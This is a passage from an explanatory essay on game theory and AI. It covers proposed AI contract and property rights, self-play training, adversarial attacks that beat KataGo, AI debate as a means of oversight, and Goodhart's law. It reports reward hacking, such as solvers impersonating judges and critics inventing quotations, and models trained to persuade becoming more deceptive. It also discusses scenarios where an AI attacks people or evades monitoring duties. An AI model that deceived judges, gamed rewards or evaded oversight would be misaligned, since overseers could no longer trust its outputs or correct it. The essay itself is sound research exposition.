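### Why a right not to be deleted may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Developers could still make an AI work for them nearly all the time, but they would have to treat it less badly. In the model, this moves some of the payoff from people to the AI in the outcome where people exploit it and it obeys.

Without the right, that cell gives the AI 0 and people 5000. The right moves an amount t from people to the AI. For the AI to prefer obeying to rebelling, t must be more than 1000. For people to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, they must keep more than 3000, so t must be less than 2000. A transfer of 1500 meets both conditions, leaving the AI with 1500 and people with 3500. But if a one-sided attack originally gave the attacker 3999 instead of 5000, t would have to be more than 1000 and less than 999. No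 such right could then maintain peace, although the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

The AI also has to believe that the right will last. Each extra point of protection it gains is a point that people lose, which is why Salib and Goldstein call these rights "roughly zero sum". The AI therefore has grounds to expect that people will take the protection back when it becomes inconvenient. The phrase describes the division of points within the cell but not the whole game, since 1500 and 3500 are both better than the 1000 that each side gets from a war.

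### How contracts are meant to help

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. They begin with an ordinary sale, in which whoever receives the goods or the money first is tempted to keep it and give nothing in return. Contract law removes the profit from cheating by letting the injured party sue.

| Outcome (buyer, seller) | No contract | Enforceable contract |
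|---|---|---|
| Both perform | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the seller performs | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Only the buyer performs | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a contract this is another prisoner's dilemma. With one, each side does better by performing whatever the other does.

People and AIs could not enforce a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there would be no court left to hear the case. But a court could enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and its right to sue for harm stops customers from using threats to bargain.

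A single sale brings each side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but sales can go on indefinitely and an attack ends them. After 1,667 sales each side has 5,001, and Salib and Goldstein argue that trade then has a higher payoff than attacking. They also cite evidence that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and that in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible between groups of people, all of whom need human labour.

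The arithmetic is weaker than it looks, because discounting later gains can make an attack worth more than any number of sales. Salib and Goldstein don't discount later gains, and write that doing so would in general just mean that more sales were needed. But if the first sale is worth 3 and each later sale counts for γ times the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.999 this comes to 3000, which is less than the 5000 an attack is worth. Trade is worth more only if γ is above 0.9994. The same calculation applies to a perfectly patient AI that sees a 1 in 1,000 chance, after each sale, that people will have nothing more to sell.

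They also assume in their model that an attacker gives up everything it earned before the attack. In the appendix, three rounds of trade bring each side 12, while attacking an opponent who doesn't attack brings a total of 10 whenever it happens. But an AI that has traded twice already has 8, and if it keeps that and attacks in the last round, it ends up with 18. Each side can foresee this, so each would attack a round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so trade never starts. An open-ended series of sales avoids this problem, but the AI then has to compare an attack with the trade still to come, and past trade no longer counts in favour of cooperating. If trade has made people richer, there is also more to seize.

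Even on Salib and Goldstein's own figures, contracts don't rule out mutual attack. They turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where mutual trade and mutual attack are both stable. If trade is worth 5001 in total, an AI does better to attack if it sees more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance that people are about to attack. If trade is worth 6000, attacking is better only when that chance is above one half. This is why Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights while AIs are still weak. People would be giving up profits they could have taken by force, which is better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

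### What people could sell to a much stronger AI

The scheme works only if people have something the AI wants. An AI that can do every job better than people might seem to have no reason to hire them.

The standard reply is comparative advantage. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing her own return would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. In the same way, an AI devoted to finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, because steering repair robots would use computing power that it could spend on finding primes.

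An AI gains by cooperating with people only if it runs short of something that people don't also need. People can live without advanced chips, so an AI short of chips gains by hiring people. But people need energy to live, so an AI short of energy would do better to repair the servers itself, take over the power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark".

They add that a more capable AI generally has more to gain from trade, because its time or computing power is worth more. Whether it does depends on what it gets better at. Suppose Alice's rate rises to $10,000 an hour, but she also learns to do her tax return in one minute. Doing it herself now costs her about $167, so she no longer hires Betty for $300. Betty could lower her price, but the theory doesn't guarantee that she could charge enough to live on.

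Comparative advantage also compares trading only with not trading, whereas the choice that matters here is between trading and taking the other side's property. For that choice, Salib and Goldstein rely on the cost of conflict. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 percent from fighting, and both would prefer an equal split. But if the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent, the AI could expect about 98 percent from fighting, so the best peaceful deal open to people would leave them roughly 2 percent. Both sides would still prefer some deal to war, and the game would still be mixed-motive, but people would do badly even under the best deal.

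Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference with AIs that could win with almost no losses and had no use for people: "We are dead either way." The harder case is an AI of moderate power that uses its earnings to reach that position. To prevent this, they would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely, or to keep their activities private, and would make the other rights conditional on duties such as reporting how they use their computing power. People could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI more than it hurt people. An AI that wanted to grow stronger would have a reason to evade each of these measures, so the plan still needs people who can detect violations and enforce the rules.

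## The view that win-or-lose scoring is a useful training method

An engineer can score a system on whether it beats an opponent without expecting it to treat people as opponents. When two copies of a chess program play each other in training, one copy's win is the other's loss, but the people running the training want a program that plays better chess. A mathematical reason for using this kind of scoring goes back to a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928.

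### A result that no opponent can reduce

Suppose a footballer is taking a penalty. Her chance of scoring depends on where she kicks and which way the goalkeeper dives.

| Chance of a goal | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| She kicks left | 30% | 90% |
| She kicks right | 90% | 50% |

If a penalty taker always kicks left, a keeper who learns this will limit her to scoring 30 percent of the time. If she kicks left at random 40 percent of the time, she scores 66 percent of the time whichever way he dives (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 90 if he goes left, 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 if he goes right). He can stop her from doing better than 66 percent by diving left 40 percent of the time.

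Von Neumann's minimax theorem is that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a number like this, called its value v:

max_p min_q E[u(p, q)] = min_q max_p E[u(p, q)] = v.

Here u is the first player's payoff, and p and q are the two players' strategies, which may be random. The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee herself, and the middle is the lowest payoff the second player can hold her to.

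In a win-or-lose game, a program has a target that doesn't depend on its opponent. In a mixed-motive game, a player can also work out a worst-case guarantee, but it may be far below what the players could get by cooperating.

A win is also hard to define incorrectly. The rules of Go define winning, and a computer can apply them to a finished board without judging how well anyone played. The CoastRunners researchers, by contrast, had to assume that a player who hit targets was also racing well.

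### Learning from copies of oneself

Self-play means training a system by having it play against copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned Go, chess and shogi this way from the rules alone, without human games.

KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns by a similar procedure. A neural network takes in the board and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses both to explore likely continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then brings the network's first choices closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results. Both sides therefore play slightly better in the next games. After the equivalent of 513 days on one graphics chip, KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. Later versions trained for the equivalent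 of more than 15,000 days on one chip.

In idealised versions of self-play, the players provably converge on minimax strategies. Real training does not come close to that, because there are reliable ways to beat KataGo, a Go program trained through self-play, while playing worse Go than it does.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found two such ways in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained attacking programs in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could run this copy but could not read its internal numbers, and in the games they could only place stones or pass.

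The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13 percent of KataGo's training budget. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. KataGo appeared to have surrounded a large area, but a few of the attacker's stones remained inside, so the area didn't count under the computer rules KataGo had trained on. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. A win is hard to misstate, but even in Go the formal rules can differ from the players' understanding of who has won.

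Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained a new attacker against the repaired program. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won all 1,048 games when the repaired program played without search, and 95.7 percent when the program examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against the unrepaired version, the attacker won 72 percent of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

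The attackers beat KataGo but were otherwise poor Go players. Amateurs could beat them, even though KataGo beats amateurs. Human experts also learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the training data, including positions from two further attackers in February 2024. However, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports another ring attack that won 56 percent of games against a version from May 2024, at 65,536 positions per move. This win rate is lower than the original attack's, so the extra training probably narrowed the range of attacks that work.

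The fault here lies in the training, since Go has a minimax value and the score correctly records who won. Self-play mostly explores positions that arise between copies of the same program, and neither copy tended to build strange rings. It tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find but can leave others untouched for thousands of days of computing. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents didn't reveal this, because those opponents weren't searching for its particular mistakes.

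### Training language models on games

Developers now also use self-play to train language models, hoping that the models will learn to reason without people having to write problems and answers. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had each model play both sides of noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a simple negotiation game. At the end of each game, the winner got 1 and the loser −1, or both got 0. This scoring makes even the negotiation zero-sum, because a player gets no reward for finding a deal that suits both sides unless it also gains more than the other player.

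Self-play training for 400 steps raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 34.0 to 44.5 percent on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. None of the training material came from those tests. Self-play on poker alone raised the score to 43.4. Training the same base model to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it to 39.7, so more than half of the gain was possible without self-play. Models with more prior training gained less: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9 to 25.9, and a version of Qwen already trained to reason rose from 60.4 to 61.8. Some of the first model's gain may therefore be behaviour that ordinary training would have added.

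The choice of opponent mattered a good deal. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 percent, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found that opponent's weaknesses. A model trained in self-play kept winning only about half its games against a slightly earlier copy of itself, because both kept improving. A fixed opponent is a little like a fixed proxy, because a learner can do well by exploiting its flaws.

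When a model plays both sides of a game, one seat may be easier to win from, so SPIRAL subtracts each seat's average result in that game from the score. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages 0.4, a win from that seat counts as 0.6 and a draw as −0.4. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

### When the other player is a partner

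The footballer's 66 percent holds against any goalkeeper, but this minimax guarantee disappears when players need to cooperate. Two people walking towards each other in a corridor pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Two copies of a program that train together might settle on keeping left and never collide. If the program then meets a person who keeps right, they collide every time.

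Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points together for delivering soup. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with a program that imitated recorded human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained with a model of a human partner. A study with real people found the same but weaker pattern.

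Overcooked is a common-payoff game, so its results don't count against zero-sum scoring. The score was also fine, since both cooks wanted more soup. The problem came from training without people, which taught agents to expect a partner who moved exactly as they did. Even with a perfect reward, an engineer can't assume that a method that works for Go will produce a good assistant.

### Turning a question into a contest

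*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that only a small number of problems are naturally two-player zero-sum games. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to turn other questions into such games. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which system said the most true and useful things, and each system trains to win.

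"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't need to know these facts beforehand. A debater who expects its opponent to expose a bad answer has a reason to start with a good one.

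The contest is zero-sum between the two AIs, but the person judging it is supposed to benefit no matter which one wins. After training, a user can also skip the debate and ask one system for an answer. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

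Counting prime numbers illustrates the claim. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose a debater claims there are 169, and must also say how many are below 500. If it gives the correct figure, 95, its total implies that there are 74 in the upper half, when there are actually 73. Its opponent points to that half, the debater must split it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

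Irving and colleagues generalise this using the theory of computation. A judge who can only make quick checks, given one answer and its supporting evidence, can settle questions in a class called NP, where a correct answer has a short proof. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class is believed to be much larger than NP and contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

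Assuming perfect debaters is a strong assumption. In the prime example, the opponent has to know which half contains the false count, and in other problems finding the flaw may take far more computation than producing the argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which the opponent only has to identify the steps on which the conclusion depends heavily, without knowing whether they are wrong. This protocol works efficiently for a more limited set of problems.

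The 2018 experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels, chosen by the debaters. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. However, the debaters could not falsify the pixels they revealed, as they could a statement in a debate held in words.

### What happens when models train on debate

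In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a capable language model through debates about mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model gives out the points. The model in training played both the solver, which answered the question, and the critic, which attacked the answer. A weaker model voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

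They also trained a solver with no critic. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed there. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. Avoiding the later decline probably matters more than the small two-point improvement, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

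In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, the judge sided with it on almost every question, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers got their results by limiting critiques to 150 words, which may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with this limit, a critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to quibble with them, because it earned points only when the solver lost points.

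Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider this partly acceptable in their summary, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic can be allowed to lie because developers discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer. That seems reasonable as long as the lies don't teach the solver anything bad, but when the judge was weaker, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them.

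It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the contest. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helped a weaker model judge code and logic puzzles, but did no training. The critic could agree with an answer it thought was right, so both sides could win. Debate improved a measure of the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings. It had no effect in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked less for itself once a critic was present. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

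A competent second opinion may be enough for checking an existing answer, but training seems to need more. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws or used a critic that didn't learn, the solver did no better than it had without a critic.

### People as judges

Debate is meant to help people, who may be easier or harder to fool than models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in all. A participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI argued for one answer, true or false, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change too small to mean much.

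The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a true belief about the topic and about half with a false one. Debate raised the group's accuracy to 57.6 percent, which is still a weak signal to train on, since guessing would give 50 percent. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. When AI models judged, accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent with GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be chance.

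These debaters had not been trained to win over their judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) explored what might happen if debaters were. They generated 68 debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most, they rewrote one side's arguments to use extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim that anchors the reader, without changing the facts of the story. Among 369 participants, these tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not it was right (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

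The study couldn't establish an effect for any single trick. It also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so 8.6 points does not estimate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge, so the filter roughly imitates how a debater would be trained.

An honest debater could use such tricks too and cancel out a dishonest one's advantage, but that would leave the judge with two manipulative arguments and no better idea of the truth. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, trace this problem to debate's basic incentive to persuade the judge, and propose having the AIs work through their disagreement together.

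### Competing for buyers, voters and attention

Companies already compete to win people over, usually without an opponent whose job is to expose false claims. Batu El and James Zou studied this kind of competition in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had language models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, had simulated audiences choose between competing versions, and trained the models on the audiences' responses.

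In one set of results from simulated audiences, a 6.3 percent rise in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. Deception and disinformation rose even though the models were told to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so a large one can start from a low base, and simulated audiences may be easier to mislead than real ones.

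If two sellers compete for one buyer, the sale is zero-sum between them, just as the verdict is between two debaters. The score depends only on the buyer's choice, so a seller earns the same point for a sale won with a false claim as for the sale of a product that works. Better play or stronger rivals would not fix this, because the score would still leave out what happens to buyers after they choose, and stronger rivals might make exaggeration more tempting. Counting refunds and complaints against the seller would help, if buyers find out that they were misled.

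## How far a points proxy can be optimised before results worsen

Training on an imperfect score usually improves the real work at first. People who expect a score-maximiser to become an opponent also expect this improvement to reverse if training continues long enough. Engineers hope to stop before that point, or to find a score for which the improvement never reverses. The two groups disagree about optimisation pressure, which is how far training or search moves a system from its starting behaviour towards a higher score.

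Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example that can be worked out by hand. A language model can give one of three answers to a question. Their true quality, meaning the chance that a user would find them acceptable, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed scoring rule gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because 40 percent of the score depends on an irrelevant feature that the worst answer has a lot of. Before training, the model gives the best answer 49 percent of the time, the middle one 49 percent and the worst one 2 percent.

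Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A lower λ, called the temperature, means more optimisation pressure. Gans calculates the first and last rows below, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Temperature | Good answer | Middling answer | Bad answer | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
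| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Limit as λ falls to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

As the temperature falls, the middling answer becomes rare first, because its score is far below the other two. Quality peaks at about 0.862, near a temperature of 0.035. By then the model hardly ever gives the middling answer, so further optimisation mostly replaces the good answer with the bad one, which scores 0.02 points higher. Below a temperature of about 0.008, the model does worse than it did before training. The average score rises throughout, so someone watching only the score wouldn't notice the decline.

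Checking the score in advance wouldn't have helped much either. The correlation between score and quality across the model's original answers is 0.88. The bad answer barely affects that figure because it appears only once in fifty.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant name four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and the effect of further optimisation depends on which one is at work. In the regressional variant, the score is quality plus noise, so selecting high scores also selects lucky noise. Suppose quality and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has an expected quality only 1 point above average, but a higher score still predicts a better answer.

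In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. People who watch a video service for two hours may enjoy it more than people who watch for ten minutes, but those who watch for sixteen hours may have fallen asleep. Gans's bad answer is an example, since the score tracks quality well except on a small set of answers that the model rarely produced before training.

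The causal variant arises when the score and the goal are correlated but raising the score does not advance the goal. For example, careful programmers may write more comments in their code. A system that earns points for comments will write them, but the points don't reward it for taking more care.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims, such as a website owner who fills pages with words that a search engine ranks highly. The other three variants can happen when nobody is trying to defeat the measure, so a fall in real results doesn't prove that a system has become an opponent.

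### Proxies that are safe at any pressure

A designer might hope to find a score that can never mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Let J_true(π) be how well a policy π does on the real goal, and J_proxy(π) its expected total on the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

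In other words, a system could move from π to π′, gain points and do worse.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns points only for the attic, it will rank cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, leaving out the kitchen is harmless, because none of the eight sets of rooms it could clean scores higher than a set the owner would prefer.

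But suppose the robot can also act at random. It could clean only the attic, for 1 point and a true value of 1. Or it could always clean the kitchen and clean the attic 90 percent of the time, for an average of 0.9 points and a true value of 1.9. The proxy that looked safe is now hackable, because the first option earns more points even though the second has a higher true value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that over all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two linear quantities don't rise in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes, this result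 doesn't assume shared resources.

The result is less serious in practice than it sounds, because one bad pair of policies anywhere makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other or the loss would be trivial. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and they leave open whether hackable proxies can be safe under limited optimisation. They also prove that safe and useful proxies always exist when a system chooses from a finite list of policies. Pan and colleagues (2022) deliberately built imperfect proxies in nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

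### Why results rise and then fall

The same linearity explains the pattern in the table. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) treats each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces. The true reward and the proxy each correspond to a direction, and the angle between these directions measures how far the two rewards disagree.

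In two dimensions, the solid is like a fenced field. Suppose the proxy rises fastest to the north and the true reward rises fastest 40 degrees east of north. A learner that walks north gains 1 unit of proxy and 0.77 units of true reward per metre. When it reaches a fence, it has to follow it, because nothing beyond is achievable. If the fence runs 30 degrees west of north, the learner still gains 0.34 units of true reward per metre. If the next fence runs 60 degrees west of north, the learner gains 0.5 units of proxy and loses 0.17 units of true reward per metre.

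The proxy stays the same throughout optimisation. At first the learner can improve both the proxy and the true reward, but eventually the limits on what it can do leave only improvements to the proxy that reduce the true reward. Whether this happens depends on those limits as well as on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, so a moderately bad proxy can be harmless in one environment and damaging in another.

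Karwowski and colleagues tested how often true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised harder. They used small simulated worlds, including grids up to 14 squares wide and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random and calculated the policies at each level of optimisation pressure, so poor learning could not explain a fall. True reward fell after an initial rise in about a fifth of cases, which is often enough to worry a designer. The rate may differ for language models, because designers choose proxies with some care rather than at random, and language models can find far more strange behaviours than an agent on a grid.

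### Rare, large errors

How badly a proxy fails can depend on rare errors. Suppose a grader scores answers correctly, except that one answer in 1,000, chosen at random, gets an accidental bonus of 100 points. Answer quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a developer keeps the top 2 percent by score, the selected answers are on average about 2.3 points better than the typical answer. If the developer keeps only the top 0.1 percent, every selected answer is there because of the bonus, and the selected answers are on average no better than the typical answer.

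Mathematicians describe this using tails, meaning how quickly the chance of a value shrinks as the value gets larger. A bell curve has a light tail, so huge values are practically impossible, while a heavy tail leaves a real chance of values many times larger than usual. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises recent theorems that compare the tail of the goal with the tail of the error, which is the gap between score and goal. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimisation keeps helping. As the error's tail gets heavier, further gains in score stop being informative about the goal and then start to go with worse results, with no limit to the loss in the worst cases.

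When scoring errors are independent of quality, as the accidental bonuses are, selecting by score can undo the earlier gains but can't push average quality below its starting point. It can fall lower only if errors raise the scores of worse answers more than those of better ones, which happens when faking a good result takes effort away from producing one.

Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't know in advance the point at which results worsen, because they can't write down the true goal and so can't measure the error's tail. The accidental bonuses partly support this, since someone who checked 100 random answers would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing none. Maier and colleagues also call the harmful regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI. That is harder to accept, because not knowing the tail doesn't make the worst tail likely, and developers can also measure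 results during training instead of predicting them.

Capping the score removes infinite tails, but optimising it can still make results worse. In Gans's example, every score lies between 0.48 and 0.64, yet quality falls by more than half from its peak.

### Measuring the curve in language models

The best-known measurements come from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To trace the whole curve, they needed to score more answers than people could judge, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold model scored its answers.

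They optimised against the proxy using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected, with no further training. In Gans's example, best-of-4 raises average quality from 0.743 to 0.844, while best-of-100 lowers it to 0.47, because the bad answer is selected whenever it appears among the candidates. A developer who freezes a model can therefore still over-optimise by sampling too many answers.

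Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For each answer the new system gives, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α measures how useful the proxy is at first, and β how quickly it becomes less useful. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, it peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidate answers. The gain returns to zero at d = 5, which would take more than a hundred billion candidates. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1), and a developer can pass it without needing so many candidates.

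Results peaked higher with larger proxy models and more training data. The coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, so small experiments might help engineers predict when results will start to worsen in larger ones. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more, though the team compared only two sizes.

The coefficients may not apply to human approval, because the experiment measured how a proxy model's scores diverged from a gold model's under optimisation. The gold model gave consistent labels, whereas human judges disagree and get tired. It was also a neural network, so it may have rated some answers highly because of its flaws.

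More recent work confirms this rise and fall with better measures of truth. In their 2026 debate experiment, Kenton and colleagues could check the solver's answers against correct ones, and the accuracy of the solver they trained without a critic rose and then fell.

The finding about model size looks less secure. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose that reward hacking gets worse as models get more capable. They argue that scoring compresses many human concerns into one number, so a valid proof and a convincing fake can get the same points. A stronger model is better at finding whichever takes less effort. It may also be able to rewrite the tests or tamper with the logs, which the models in Gao's experiment could not do. This hypothesis connects many separate findings but doesn't supply a new curve. Still, it is a good reason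 not to extend the 2022 result from models that write a single answer to agents that can use tools.

### Penalising distance from the starting behaviour

The standard remedy is to charge the system for moving away from where it started. Developers train the policy π to maximise

E[score] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy. The solution multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(score/λ), which is the formula behind the first table. The temperature in that table is therefore the strength of the penalty. At 0.035 the penalty works very well, and below 0.008 the model would have been better off without training. The formula for the penalty doesn't say which value to use, and a developer who sees only scores can't tell.

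In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty mainly stopped the model from going as far, much as ending training sooner would. It did not improve the gold score the model reached at a given distance. They warned that this result could depend on their settings.

Heavy-tailed errors can make the divergence penalty ineffective. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t points is 1/t². A model can raise its average score by about 2 points, with a divergence of about 0.006, by giving answers with errors above 1,000 once in every 1,000 attempts. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in every million attempts, it gains the same 2 points with a divergence of about 0.00001. The divergence needed for this gain keeps shrinking as the model targets larger errors. With a light-tailed error whose chance of exceeding t is exp(−t), the same gain requires a divergence of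 at least 0.9.

Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high scores while diverging very little from the starting model and being no more useful than it. When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, results keep improving as the penalty is weakened. The errors they found in real reward models were consistent with light tails, which suggests that the reward models of the time mostly avoided this failure, but it remains a possibility to check for in each new scoring system.

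Gans gives another reason to limit optimisation, which applies even when the score contains no error. Suppose one answer rates 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for caution, and another rates 0.6 and 0.9. A score that gives helpfulness 70 percent of the weight ranks the first answer higher, by 0.78 to 0.69. Under strong optimisation the model will give only that answer. A user who wants the weights reversed then gets 0.62 when 0.81 was available. A stronger penalty keeps both answers in use, as does leaving the model unchanged and choosing among its answers afterwards, if there is time to generate several.

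### Stopping early

If results rise and then fall, a developer can try to stop training at the peak. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from their geometry, which requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training continues as long as every possible true reward within θ of the proxy would still improve, and stops when the training path bends more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction.

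In the field example, a developer who knows that the true reward lies within 40 degrees of north can safely follow a fence up to 50 degrees from north. Under this rule, the developer can follow the fence at 30 degrees but stops at the one at 60, just before the true reward would have fallen, without having to measure the true reward along the way.

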